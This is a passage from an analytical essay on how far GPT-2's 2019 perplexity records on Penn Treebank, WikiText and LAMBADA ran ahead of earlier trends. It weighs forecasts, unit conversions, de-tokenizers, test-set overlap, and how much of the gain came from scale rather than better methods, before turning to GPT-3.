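### The Metaculus forecast for 2019

Leaving out GPT-2 also affected the result of a public forecast on the prediction website Metaculus. The question, *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* (2019), opened on 19 January 2019, 26 days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and closed on 1 January 2020. The median prediction of the 33 forecasters was 39.6, with half of the probability between 35.5 and 44.3.

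Metaculus resolved the question at 50.1. This seems wrong at first, because Gong and colleagues had published a lower score, 46.54, before the question opened, and GPT-2 had scored 35.76 during the year.

The likely explanation is in Melis and colleagues' results. Their model scored exactly 50.1 on Penn Treebank without dynamic evaluation, when they averaged its predictions over 200 versions of the network, each with different random parts switched off. The match suggests the question excluded both dynamic evaluation and extra training data. That would rule out the 46.54 from Gong and colleagues, GPT-2's 35.76 and the 44.8 that Melis and colleagues got with dynamic evaluation.

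Papers with Code also lists a score of 47.17 from August 2018 for an ensemble of five of Takase and colleagues' models, so ensembles presumably didn't count either. The best earlier single-model score under those rules was 52.38, also from Takase and colleagues, so the record fell by only 2.3 points, which was close to the recent trend. If the record had kept falling as it did from November 2017 to August 2018, it would have been 49.4 in September 2019.

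The forecasters therefore overestimated progress among the models that counted. But their median forecast of 39.6 was worse than GPT-2's actual score, so they would have been slightly too pessimistic if every model had counted. We can't use the median to infer what people expected before GPT-2, because it is undated and forecasting stayed open for more than ten months after the announcement. Some forecasters might have seen GPT-2's score and thought it would count.

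A later question stated the restriction in its title. Metaculus (2021) asked for the best WikiText-103 perplexity as of 14 February 2023 among "models not trained on extra data". The median forecast was 15.5 and the result was 14.8, a miss of 0.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the Penn Treebank question. The clearer wording at least specified which series to extrapolate, but one pair of questions on different benchmarks can't show that it was responsible for the smaller miss.

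### Models with extra training data

Papers with Code lists no model with extra training data before GPT-2 on either Penn Treebank or WikiText-2. There is therefore no earlier rate of progress for such models to compare GPT-2 with, though that comparison might have been fairer.

The next best comparison is with what models from 2018 could have scored if someone had tried. Two months after GPT-2, Wang, Li and Smola (2019) did try, in *Language Models with Transformers*. They fine-tuned GPT (GPT-2's predecessor) and BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They hid the later words from BERT so that it could work as a language model.

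With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT had a perplexity of 62.40 on Penn Treebank and GPT had 68.79, both worse than an LSTM trained only on the benchmark. This was partly because updating all of a large model's weights on so little text led to overfitting.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a program to search for a better arrangement. In each of ten rounds, it made random changes to the best network so far. It could freeze some of the transformer's layers, so that fine-tuning didn't change them, and add LSTM layers before or after the transformer. It then fine-tuned the new network and kept it only if its validation perplexity was lower. The larger version of BERT gave the best results, with perplexities of 31.34 on Penn Treebank, 34.11 on WikiText-2 and 20.42 on WikiText-103.

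The Penn Treebank scores of GPT-2 and Wang and colleagues' model are in different units. Wang and colleagues averaged over word pieces, while Radford and colleagues divided by the benchmark's own word count. If a model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/5, its perplexity is 5 per piece but 25 per word. Wang and colleagues concluded that their model had beaten GPT-2 with about a quarter of the parameters, and Papers with Code also ranks it higher, but both comparisons mix the two units.

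Multiplying a score's log perplexity by the average number of pieces per word converts it to a per-word score. We can estimate that number from a baseline by Wang and colleagues, who retrained Yang and colleagues' LSTM using BERT's word pieces and no extra training data. Its Penn Treebank perplexity was 38.04 instead of 54.44, and they thought the change of vocabulary was the likely cause. If the two versions were equally good at predicting whole words, there were about 1.10 pieces per word. The same comparison on WikiText-2 also gives 1.10, and it gives about 1.05 for GPT's pieces.

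*Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes larger models of GPT-2's type, provides a check with a different vocabulary. It reports 245,566 words and 270,329 pieces in the WikiText-103 test set, which is again 1.10 pieces per word. The table uses these ratios.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT after the search, per piece | 31.34 | 34.11 | 20.42 |
| The same, estimated per word | 44 | 49 | 28 |
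| GPT after the search, per piece | 40.87 | 46.62 | 34.24 |
| The same, estimated per word | 49 | 57 | 41 |
| Record before GPT-2, per word | 46.54 | 39.14 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2, zero-shot, per word | 35.76 | 18.34 | 17.48 |

On these estimates, BERT didn't beat GPT-2 on any of the three benchmarks. The Penn Treebank result is sensitive to the conversion, because BERT's 31.34 would equal GPT-2's 35.76 if there were only 1.04 pieces per word. Only a much larger error would change the order on the other two.

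A model from 2018 could still have taken the Penn Treebank record. The estimated score of 44 is about 8 points better than Takase and colleagues' 52.38, the best earlier result from a single model without dynamic evaluation, and halfway from there to GPT-2's score. Wang and colleagues didn't use dynamic evaluation, but they expected it to improve their scores further. The search with the smaller BERT also took little compute, running for 0.15 days (less than four hours) on a single graphics processor for Penn Treebank.

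If someone had published a score of 44 in October 2018, when BERT came out, GPT-2 would have been 0.7 years ahead of the long trend on the raw scale and 1.4 years ahead on the logarithmic scale, instead of 1.0 and 2.0. Some of GPT-2's lead on Penn Treebank existed because nobody had yet tried this on an old benchmark.

Wang and colleagues may also have underestimated what GPT could do. Their ordinary fine-tuned GPT had a perplexity of 80.60 per piece on WikiText-2, while the smallest GPT-2, which is the same size, reached 29.41 per word without any fine-tuning. WebText was probably better preparation than the books GPT had learned from, but the gap is very large. They gave GPT a new, untrained output layer and trained it on stretches of only 64 pieces, although the original could use 512. Both choices could have raised its perplexity.

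The same uncertainty about units affects the best-known fine-tuned score for GPT-2. *Hydra* (2021), a paper on software for training large models, reports a perplexity of 15.17 on WikiText-2 after one pass through the training set, compared with 18.34 zero-shot. If both figures are per word, fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 17%. But if the 15.17 is per piece, at 1.10 pieces per word it equals about 20 per word, which is worse than the zero-shot score. The thesis result for the smallest model is better evidence because it is measured per word.

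### Zero-shot models alone

Comparing GPT-2 only with other zero-shot models would remove the advantage of training for each test, but GPT-2 had no real zero-shot predecessors on these benchmarks. The smallest GPT-2, which is the same size as GPT and scored 65.85 on Penn Treebank, could serve as a rough stand-in for a zero-shot model of 2018. However, a single earlier point isn't enough to calculate a rate of progress, and this model was trained on data that OpenAI hadn't yet assembled when it trained GPT.

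Researchers could have built a series of zero-shot scores by taking each year's best model trained on Wikipedia or news and testing it on the other benchmarks. The scores would probably have been poor, especially as many of those models had fixed vocabularies that didn't match the benchmarks, so GPT-2's lead over such a series might have been much bigger than its lead over the published records.

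Later scores don't help to establish a rate of progress before GPT-2. The next zero-shot record on Penn Treebank was GPT-3's 20.50, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) compares directly with GPT-2's result. It came 15 months after GPT-2, so it isn't evidence of what people should have expected beforehand.

### Did the de-tokenizers give GPT-2 an unfair advantage?

GPT-2's scores also depend on how OpenAI prepared the text. The benchmarks contain formatting that rarely appears on web pages, such as spaces before commas and "don't" split into "do" and "n't". Models trained on a benchmark learn these conventions. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues used de-tokenizers to restore ordinary spelling and spacing, which improved its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

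The resulting probabilities are still valid because the de-tokenizers are reversible, which means that no two benchmark texts turn into the same ordinary text. The probability that GPT-2 gives to the ordinary text can therefore count as the probability of the benchmark text, and the total over all possible benchmark texts can't exceed one. If two benchmark texts turned into the same ordinary text, its probability would be counted twice, so the total could exceed one and the perplexity would be too low.

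The score must also use the original word count. Suppose the benchmark contains "i do n't know", which counts as four words, and GPT-2 gives "i don't know" a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. Using the three words of ordinary spelling would give 21.5, which wouldn't be comparable with the old records.

Splitting words into pieces is harmless for a similar reason. GPT-2 could often produce the same text from different combinations of pieces, and the text's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these combinations. Scoring only the usual combination leaves out some of that total, so if anything it makes GPT-2 look slightly worse.

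GPT-2's scores can be valid and still include some help from the de-tokenizers, which Radford and colleagues themselves call "a simple form of domain adaptation". Somebody looked at each benchmark's conventions and removed them for GPT-2, so the test wasn't quite as blind as "zero-shot" implies. Radford and colleagues don't give the gain for each benchmark, but the table shows the scores with the smallest and largest gains they report added back.

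| Benchmark | GPT-2 as published | 2.5 points added | 5 points added | Old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 35.76 | 38.26 | 40.76 | 46.54 |
| WikiText-2 | 18.34 | 20.84 | 23.34 | 39.14 |
| WikiText-103 | 17.48 | 19.98 | 22.48 | 18.3 |

GPT-2 keeps its records on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 whether 2.5 or 5 points are added to its scores. With 2.5 points added, it is 0.7 to 1.4 years ahead of the long trend on Penn Treebank and 0.5 to 1.3 years ahead on WikiText-2. On WikiText-103, it loses the record with 2.5 points added and falls 0.2 to 0.3 years behind the trend. With 5 points added, it is 0.5 to 0.6 years behind on that test.

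LAMBADA is less of a concern because Radford and colleagues used a version without preprocessing, which probably left little for a de-tokenizer to undo.

The published scores seem better to use. The earlier models had already learned the formatting from their training sets, so it had little effect on their scores, and being trained on normal punctuation doesn't make a model worse at English. But a record that depends on which scores are used, as the WikiText-103 record does, is weak evidence of a jump.

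Differences in scoring can change perplexity more than the de-tokenizers do. *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* reports a zero-shot perplexity of 25.38 on WikiText-103 for the smallest GPT-2, while Radford and colleagues report 37.50. Averaging over pieces instead of words could explain the gap if there were 1.12 pieces per word. Differences in formatting or in how much earlier text the model could see may also have contributed.

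### Had GPT-2 already read the test texts?

Another risk of extra training data is that some WebText pages may include parts of the test texts, in which case GPT-2 might have memorized passages instead of predicting them.

Radford and colleagues searched WebText for every eight-word sequence in the test texts, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They stored WebText's sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact index that can give false matches but never misses a real one. They kept the rate of false matches to at most one in a hundred million searches. They also searched each benchmark's own training set for the same sequences.

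| Benchmark | Test sequences also in its own training set | Test sequences also in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |

On average, 3.2% of the test sequences were in WebText and 5.9% were in the benchmarks' own training sets. Many of the matches were common phrases, but some were longer duplicated passages. GPT-2 had more overlap than the specialised models on WikiText-2 and text8, and less on the other four.

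Suppose, as an extreme case, that GPT-2 had memorised the overlapping share of each test perfectly, so that those words added nothing to its average loss. Its perplexity on the remaining words would be 36.9 on Penn Treebank, 19.2 on WikiText-2 and 18.8 on WikiText-103. The first two would still beat the previous records easily. The third would be worse than the previous record of 18.3, but the same correction would raise that record to 24.5, because the record-holding model's training set overlapped more with the test.

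The real effect was probably much smaller. On LAMBADA, where the average overlap was 1.2%, Radford and colleagues removed every passage with any overlap and scored GPT-2 again. Its perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7, and its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, still well above the previous record of 59.23%. GPT-2 did better by about 2 points of perplexity on passages with more than 15% overlap, but only one passage in 200 had significant overlap.

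GPT-2 also performed about equally well on the WebText pages it was trained on and on those held back from training. A model that had memorised much of its training text would have done noticeably better on the pages it had seen.

Wikipedia text may also have got into WebText through other websites, even though OpenAI had removed the Wikipedia pages themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected that WebText still contained text similar to Wikipedia, and offered this as a reason why GPT-2 beat their model on WikiText-2. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that only about 1.2% of a thousand 20-word sequences from the WikiText-103 training set also appeared in WebText. Exact copying was therefore rare, but this search can't detect paraphrases or other pages about the same subjects.

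BERT had a more direct advantage, since its training text included the English Wikipedia, the source of the WikiText benchmarks. It still had a higher (worse) perplexity than GPT-2 on both, even before the conversion to whole words.

The problem became more serious with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* omits the four benchmarks based on Wikipedia because GPT-3's training data contained them entirely, and One Billion Word because the training data contained a large part of it. Penn Treebank remained usable because its text predates the modern internet.

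## Did the gain come from scale, and did the pace last?

GPT-2 beat the old records mainly because OpenAI trained a much larger model on much more text, taken from the web. New methods contributed little. On Penn Treebank, GPT-2 took the record from small specialised models, and the faster pace lasted at least until May 2020, when GPT-3, another large model trained on web text, lowered the record perplexity to 20.50. Progress slowed among models trained only on a benchmark's own text.

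### The four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI trained all four versions of GPT-2 on the same text and with the same design, so the differences between their scores come from size. The table gives each model's lead over the long Penn Treebank trend, as if it were the only model OpenAI had trained.

| Parameters | Penn Treebank perplexity | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 65.85 | −3.0 | −3.6 |
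| 345 million | 47.33 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 762 million | 40.31 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,542 million | 35.76 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Only the two largest GPT-2 models beat the old record of 46.54. The smallest did about as well as the record model of July 2016. OpenAI improved the score from 65.85 with the smallest model to 35.76 with the largest by making one design 13 times larger. At the pace of 2012 to 2018, the field would have needed 4.1 years on the raw scale, or 5.5 years on the logarithmic scale, to make the same improvement.

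The other benchmarks follow the same pattern. With LAMBADA scored by perplexity, the smallest model beat the old record on three of the eight benchmarks, the next, with 345 million parameters, on four, the third on six and the largest on seven.

Each doubling of the parameters helped a little less than the one before, cutting Penn Treebank perplexity by about 19% between the first two model sizes, 13% between the middle two and 11% between the last two. But Radford and colleagues report that all four models still underfit WebText, meaning they hadn't yet learned all they could from it. Longer training kept improving their scores on held-out pages. OpenAI could probably have got a better score with more computing power, without new ideas.

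Making the model larger wouldn't have helped this much without WebText, so "scale" here means parameters, text and the computing power needed for training.

### Early on the calendar but on schedule for computing power

A language model can perform just as well as the computing power used to train it predicts and still arrive years early. For example, suppose perplexity falls by 10% whenever a lab doubles the computing power it uses for training, and the leading lab doubles it every six months. The record then falls by 19% a year. If a rival uses 16 times as much computing power as the leader, which is four doublings, its perplexity will be 34% lower. That fits the trend for computing power, but the model is two years early because the leader would have needed that long to make four doublings.

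Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-2. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece of training text. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT and more than ten times the data, so its training took over a hundred times as much computation if both models made the same number of passes through their text.

The gap between GPT-2 and the old Penn Treebank record holder was even larger. GPT-2 had 70 times as many parameters and about 7,000 times as much training text. Even if the smaller model made a thousand passes through its text and GPT-2 made only one, GPT-2 would still have used nearly 500 times as much computing.

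In online discussions of GPT-3, some forecasters argued that when a lab gets a better score by spending more along a curve it already knew, the discontinuity is in spending, not technology. They argued that any break in language modelling around 2018 and 2019 would be of this sort, and that a forecaster could predict such breaks by asking who is able and willing to spend more. Others replied that a model that lowers the record sharply and early is still a jump, whether its developers had a new idea or a bigger budget.

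The reply is right about measuring years of progress, because the formula uses only scores and dates. AI Impacts singled out a jump in chess ratings even though faster computers probably caused part of it. But the cause of a gain matters for predicting what comes next, because a budget can't grow a hundredfold very often. It also matters for judging whether OpenAI had discovered something that its rivals couldn't have copied by spending the same amount.

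### Separating scale from better methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate the two causes using the same kind of scores. They collected over 400 language models tested on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, including 25 they tested themselves. For about 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text that the analysis needed.

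They then fitted an equation to the scores. In its simplest form it is

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where L is log perplexity, N_eff is the "effective" number of parameters and D_eff the "effective" amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The effective number of parameters is the real number multiplied by a factor that grows by a fixed percentage every year, and the effective amount of text works in the same way with its own growth rate. If methods never improved, both growth rates would be zero, and only a bigger model or more text could lower L. If a 2018 model beats a 2014 model with the same parameters and the same amount of text, the equation attributes the difference to better methods.

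The two growth rates combine into one for effective computing power. The study's central estimate is that effective computing power doubled every 8.4 months, meaning that the computing power needed for a given perplexity halved in that time (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). To illustrate with invented rates, if improved methods doubled the effective parameters every 21 months and the effective text every 14 months, effective computing power would double every 1 ÷ (1/21 + 1/14) = 8.4 months.

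The interval is wide partly because models got bigger while methods improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted scores they had left out. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an even wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

They also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between particular models. The estimate depends on the order in which the factors are added, because extra text helps a large model more than a small one. So they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. The table sums their figures for parameters and text under "scale", and their figures for the two kinds of efficiency under "methods".

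| Improvement explained | Scale | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-2 | 75% | 25% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 | 87% | 13% |
| Baevski and Auli's transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The last row fits OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an existing design. About half of the predicted improvement over Baevski and Auli's model came from more parameters and nearly half from more text.

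These percentages are less precise than they look. The equation counts better training text as a better method, because it doesn't separate the quality of the text from how well the network uses it. It also counts a word from the web the same as a word from Wikipedia, which favours GPT-2 on the WikiText tests. The study warns that its equation is unreliable over short periods, so it can't settle whether GPT-2 was a jump. One of its charts shows computing power rising sharply around 2018 and 2019 and then returning to its earlier growth rate, but the study describes the chart as stylised.

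### What a hundredfold increase in computing is worth

The same study can be used to estimate how much sooner a result could arrive because of a big increase in spending. It cites an estimate that the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. If better methods also doubled effective computing power every 8.4 months, the combined doubling time was 3.5 months. A lab that suddenly used a hundred times as much computing power as its rivals would be 6.6 doublings ahead, or 1.9 years at that rate. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.3 years.

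This is close to GPT-2's lead of one to two years over the long Penn Treebank trend. The agreement is partly luck, since the Penn Treebank record holders were small networks that didn't follow the general growth in computing power. Still, it suggests that a hundredfold increase in computing power should produce a lead of about a year or two. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year lead would require about 20 billion times as much computing power.

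### Do better methods only pay off at scale?

Newer work has changed the estimates of how fast methods improve and cast doubt on whether there is a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements by swapping one component of a small modern transformer at a time for an older version and measuring how much more computing it took to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped.

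This was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. At the amounts of computing typical of 2017, it would have been about 77 times as efficient. Extending the curves to 2023 and adding other improvements gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

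The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total considerably. But the general finding helps explain GPT-2's results. Transformers had made no difference to the Penn Treebank record while researchers trained small networks on little text. They became much more useful once OpenAI could spend enough to train a large one and had more text to train it on.

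It also means nobody can divide GPT-2's gain cleanly between scale and methods. Scaling up an LSTM by the same amount would have helped less, and a transformer without the extra computing power would have had a smaller advantage over an LSTM. The 95% in the table above depends on assuming that a better method multiplies effective computing power by the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues describe another problem, similar to the choice of comparison set: the measured rate of progress can depend on the baseline model. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

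Other recent estimates use broader tests than perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They then used families of models with the same training recipe to estimate how much capability extra computing adds, and attributed the remaining progress to methods. Their results varied greatly depending on which family they used.

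*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest and latest groups of models, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency from better methods |
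|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.5 times |

The range has not narrowed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 8.4-month figure, pooling it with three others, including an estimate of nine months for image classification on ImageNet.

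The disagreement has a limited effect on the estimate for GPT-2. If computing power doubles every six months, the four central estimates in the table make a hundredfold increase worth between 1.4 and 2.2 years of progress. The studies also disagree about how much scale contributes at the frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on the study's combined scale. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 of those points, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power, which grew by a factor of almost 5,000 between the top models at the start and end of the period they studied. If they are right, GPT-2 was an early example of a reliance on scale that later became normal.

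### How early was GPT-3?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months after GPT-2. It had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, about 113 times as many. Its zero-shot perplexity on Penn Treebank was 20.50, compared with 35.76 for GPT-2. In log perplexity, that is a fall of 0.556, about twice GPT-2's own gain.

| Trend before GPT-3 | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
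| July 2012 to September 2018, leaving out GPT-2 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| July 2012 to February 2019, ending with GPT-2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| September 2018 to February 2019, the last two records | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The first row is the best guide to whether the pace lasted. GPT-2 was 1.0 to 2.0 years ahead of the trend up to 2018, and GPT-3 was further ahead of the same trend. The lead would have stayed about the same if GPT-2 had been a single lucky step and progress had then continued at the old rate. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, log perplexity fell about four times as fast per year as it had from 2012 to 2018, although raw perplexity fell only 1.7 times as fast.

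GPT-3 came slightly later than GPT-2's own rate of progress would predict (last row). That rate is measured over a five-month window that consists entirely of GPT-2's jump.

In 2021 a forecaster estimated GPT-3's lead with a different method, fitting straight lines to plots of record log perplexity against date on several benchmarks. One version used a single point for each record, and another used the standing record every 14 days, so a record that stood for a year counted about 26 times. The forecaster mainly wanted to predict when the lines would reach the estimated limit of predictability in English, and the answer was typically the early or mid 2020s. On the Penn Treebank chart, GPT-3 also appeared to have arrived one or two years early, which the forecaster considered a real discontinuity but not a very shocking one.

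The lead depends heavily on which points the line is fitted to. A line fitted to the eleven Penn Treebank records from Mikolov and Zweig to Gong and colleagues puts GPT-2 ahead by 0.9 years on the raw scale and 2.0 years on the logarithmic scale. This nearly matches the standard calculation, which uses only the first and last of those records. Adding GPT-2 to the line puts GPT-3 ahead by 1.3 years on the raw scale and 4.4 years on the logarithmic scale.

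The logarithmic figure is more than twice the forecaster's estimate. But including GPT-3 in the fit pulls the trend line towards it and makes its lead look smaller. The lead falls to 2.2 years if the fit includes both GPT-3 and the score of 31.3 that leaderboards list for Wang and colleagues' BERT model. Including either seems wrong here, because a new result shouldn't help define the trend it is judged against, and the BERT score is per word piece, so it isn't comparable with the others.

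Leaderboard dates can mislead too. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word*, an archived leaderboard, lists a score of 46.34 under August 2017, better than the 46.54 that Radford and colleagues gave as the record. But the model builds on Yang and colleagues' design, which first appeared in November 2017, so the date probably belongs to an earlier version of the paper. Using this score as the record would reduce GPT-2's gain by only 0.2 points, but a regression using the listed date would place the fast progress of 2017 several months too early.

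### GPT-3 on LAMBADA

LAMBADA is the only other benchmark of the four for which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a GPT-3 score. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 63.24% with GPT-2 to 76.2% with GPT-3. That is 10.4 points a year, about twice the pace of 2016 to 2018.

A model with 8 billion parameters and Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, came out between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Turing-NLG reached 68.0%, only 1.5 points better than the 8-billion-parameter model despite being twice the size. GPT-3, ten times larger than Turing-NLG, gained another eight points, although some researchers had concluded that making models and datasets much larger was no longer a promising approach.

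OpenAI also tested GPT-3 "few-shot", which means putting some solved examples in the text before each question, without further training. Each example was a passage with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. This format made it clear that the answer was exactly one word, so GPT-3 did not need the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Accuracy rose to 86.4% and perplexity fell to 1.92. Chu and colleagues tested one person, who got 86 out of 100 passages right.

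That comparison slightly favours GPT-3 because some of LAMBADA was in its training data, though OpenAI found that this had a negligible effect. The prompt format mattered more, since GPT-3 scored 72.5% with one solved example, worse than with none, and the smallest model's score fell by almost 20 points with several examples. Few-shot scores therefore don't belong in the same series as GPT-2's zero-shot scores.

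### Models without extra training data

Models that learned only from a benchmark's own text improved much more slowly. On Penn Treebank they reached 46.01 in June 2019 with a method that adds small disturbances during training, and Melis and colleagues' modified LSTM reached 44.8 that September. Both models had fewer than 25 million parameters. At their pace since November 2017, such models would have needed another 15 years on the raw scale, or 23 on the logarithmic one, to reach the score GPT-3 achieved eight months after the LSTM result.

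WikiText-103 had been the exception in 2018, when its record was falling quickly, but progress there slowed too. The record perplexity without extra data fell from 18.3 in January 2019 to 14.8 in February 2023, when Metaculus resolved its question. That is 0.9 points a year, compared with 10.8 before GPT-2. In log perplexity, the yearly fall was about an eighth to a seventh of the earlier rate.

Progress on WikiText-103 probably slowed because 103 million words had become a small training set. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 had reached this stage in 2018, and WikiText-103 followed once transformers had made most of the easy gains. The slowdown would have made any later jump look larger when measured in years. On the slow trend of 2019 to 2023, a 10% cut in WikiText-103 perplexity would have counted as two years of progress. GPT-2 looked barely ahead on this benchmark partly because it arrived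 while the specialised models were still improving fast.

### A single step, a steeper trend or a change of series?

The three descriptions imply different results after GPT-2. On Penn Treebank, GPT-3 was further ahead of the old trend than GPT-2 had been. That doesn't fit a single step, after which the record would have continued at its old pace from a lower level.

A steeper trend fits the overall record better. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are two fast results in a row, which is enough to count as a new trend under AI Impacts' usual rule. But both came from the same company, and there is no later score to test the new trend. With so few points, it is easy to see an acceleration that isn't there. Even with far more models and benchmarks, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulated data.

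A switch from one kind of model to another explains more than either of the other two possibilities. The models that had held the Penn Treebank record kept improving slowly after February 2019, as they had in 2018. The record perplexity fell faster because large models trained on general text now held it, and their scores depended on budgets that were growing quickly. On WikiText-103, large transformers already held the record, so GPT-2's lead there was small.

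The growth in model sizes supports this reading. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 300 million, and then to 1.5 billion with GPT-2. Models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters followed within about a year, and then GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-2 was about five times the size of the model before it, the 8-billion-parameter model was about five times the size of GPT-2, and GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the 17-billion-parameter model.

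The computing power behind these models also kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth at about five times a year for the most compute-intensive models, slightly more than the fourfold growth implied by doubling every six months. It is less certain that perplexity would have kept falling at the rate between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The power law in OpenAI's tests held for a further two orders of magnitude of computing with only small departures, but a power law gives smaller gains per doubling as the model improves. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, each doubling of the parameters cut Penn Treebank perplexity by about 8%, down from 11% between the two largest versions of GPT-2.

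### Why the series ended

GPT-3's score from May 2020 is still at the top of the Penn Treebank table on OpenCodePapers. Researchers could have kept measuring, because the old texts are still available. Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves for their 2024 study.

But leading labs had less and less reason to report these scores. The WikiText tests no longer meant much for models trained on Wikipedia. Penn Treebank didn't have that problem, but its text isn't clearly divided into examples, so OpenAI could test GPT-3 on it only zero-shot. The GPT-3 paper was mainly about few-shot learning, which it studied using over two dozen other datasets.

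No single long-running benchmark replaced them. Newer tests often become too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues had to combine 38 of them to get a long trend. Penn Treebank had lasted as a test of neural language models for most of a decade, long enough to measure the rate of progress before GPT-2. Its records stopped just as the new series was beginning, so the rate after GPT-2 is based on one 15-month interval.

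## Does perplexity capture what surprised people about GPT-2?

Perplexity captures only part of what surprised people about GPT-2. In February 2019, they mostly talked about the text it wrote and the range of tasks it could attempt, and rarely mentioned perplexity. Among models of the same kind, lower perplexity goes with better performance on most tasks. But nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come with which perplexity, and a model could nearly match GPT-2's score on one benchmark yet have very different abilities.

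### Reactions in February 2019

OpenAI's own announcement put GPT-2's writing ahead of its benchmark scores. Its opening sentence mentions coherent paragraphs first, then the benchmark records, then translation, summarization and other tasks that GPT-2 could do without training for them. The sample texts also come before the table of scores. OpenAI thought the samples were close to human quality, though it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half were reasonable. GPT-2 also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

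The press mostly wrote about the same things. The Verge's *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019) reported that GPT-2 had set records on tests it hadn't trained for, but gave no perplexities. Vincent found the writing easy to recognise as a machine's and was more impressed by GPT-2's flexibility. It could translate a little French, for instance, apparently because WebText contained some French phrases next to their English meanings. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, told him that specialised systems translated far better, but that "the fact it can do it at all is crazy". The Next Web's *OpenAI's new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019) called the text "surprisingly convincing". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likened Stu-Bot, an earlier text generator, to a dripping tap and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls.

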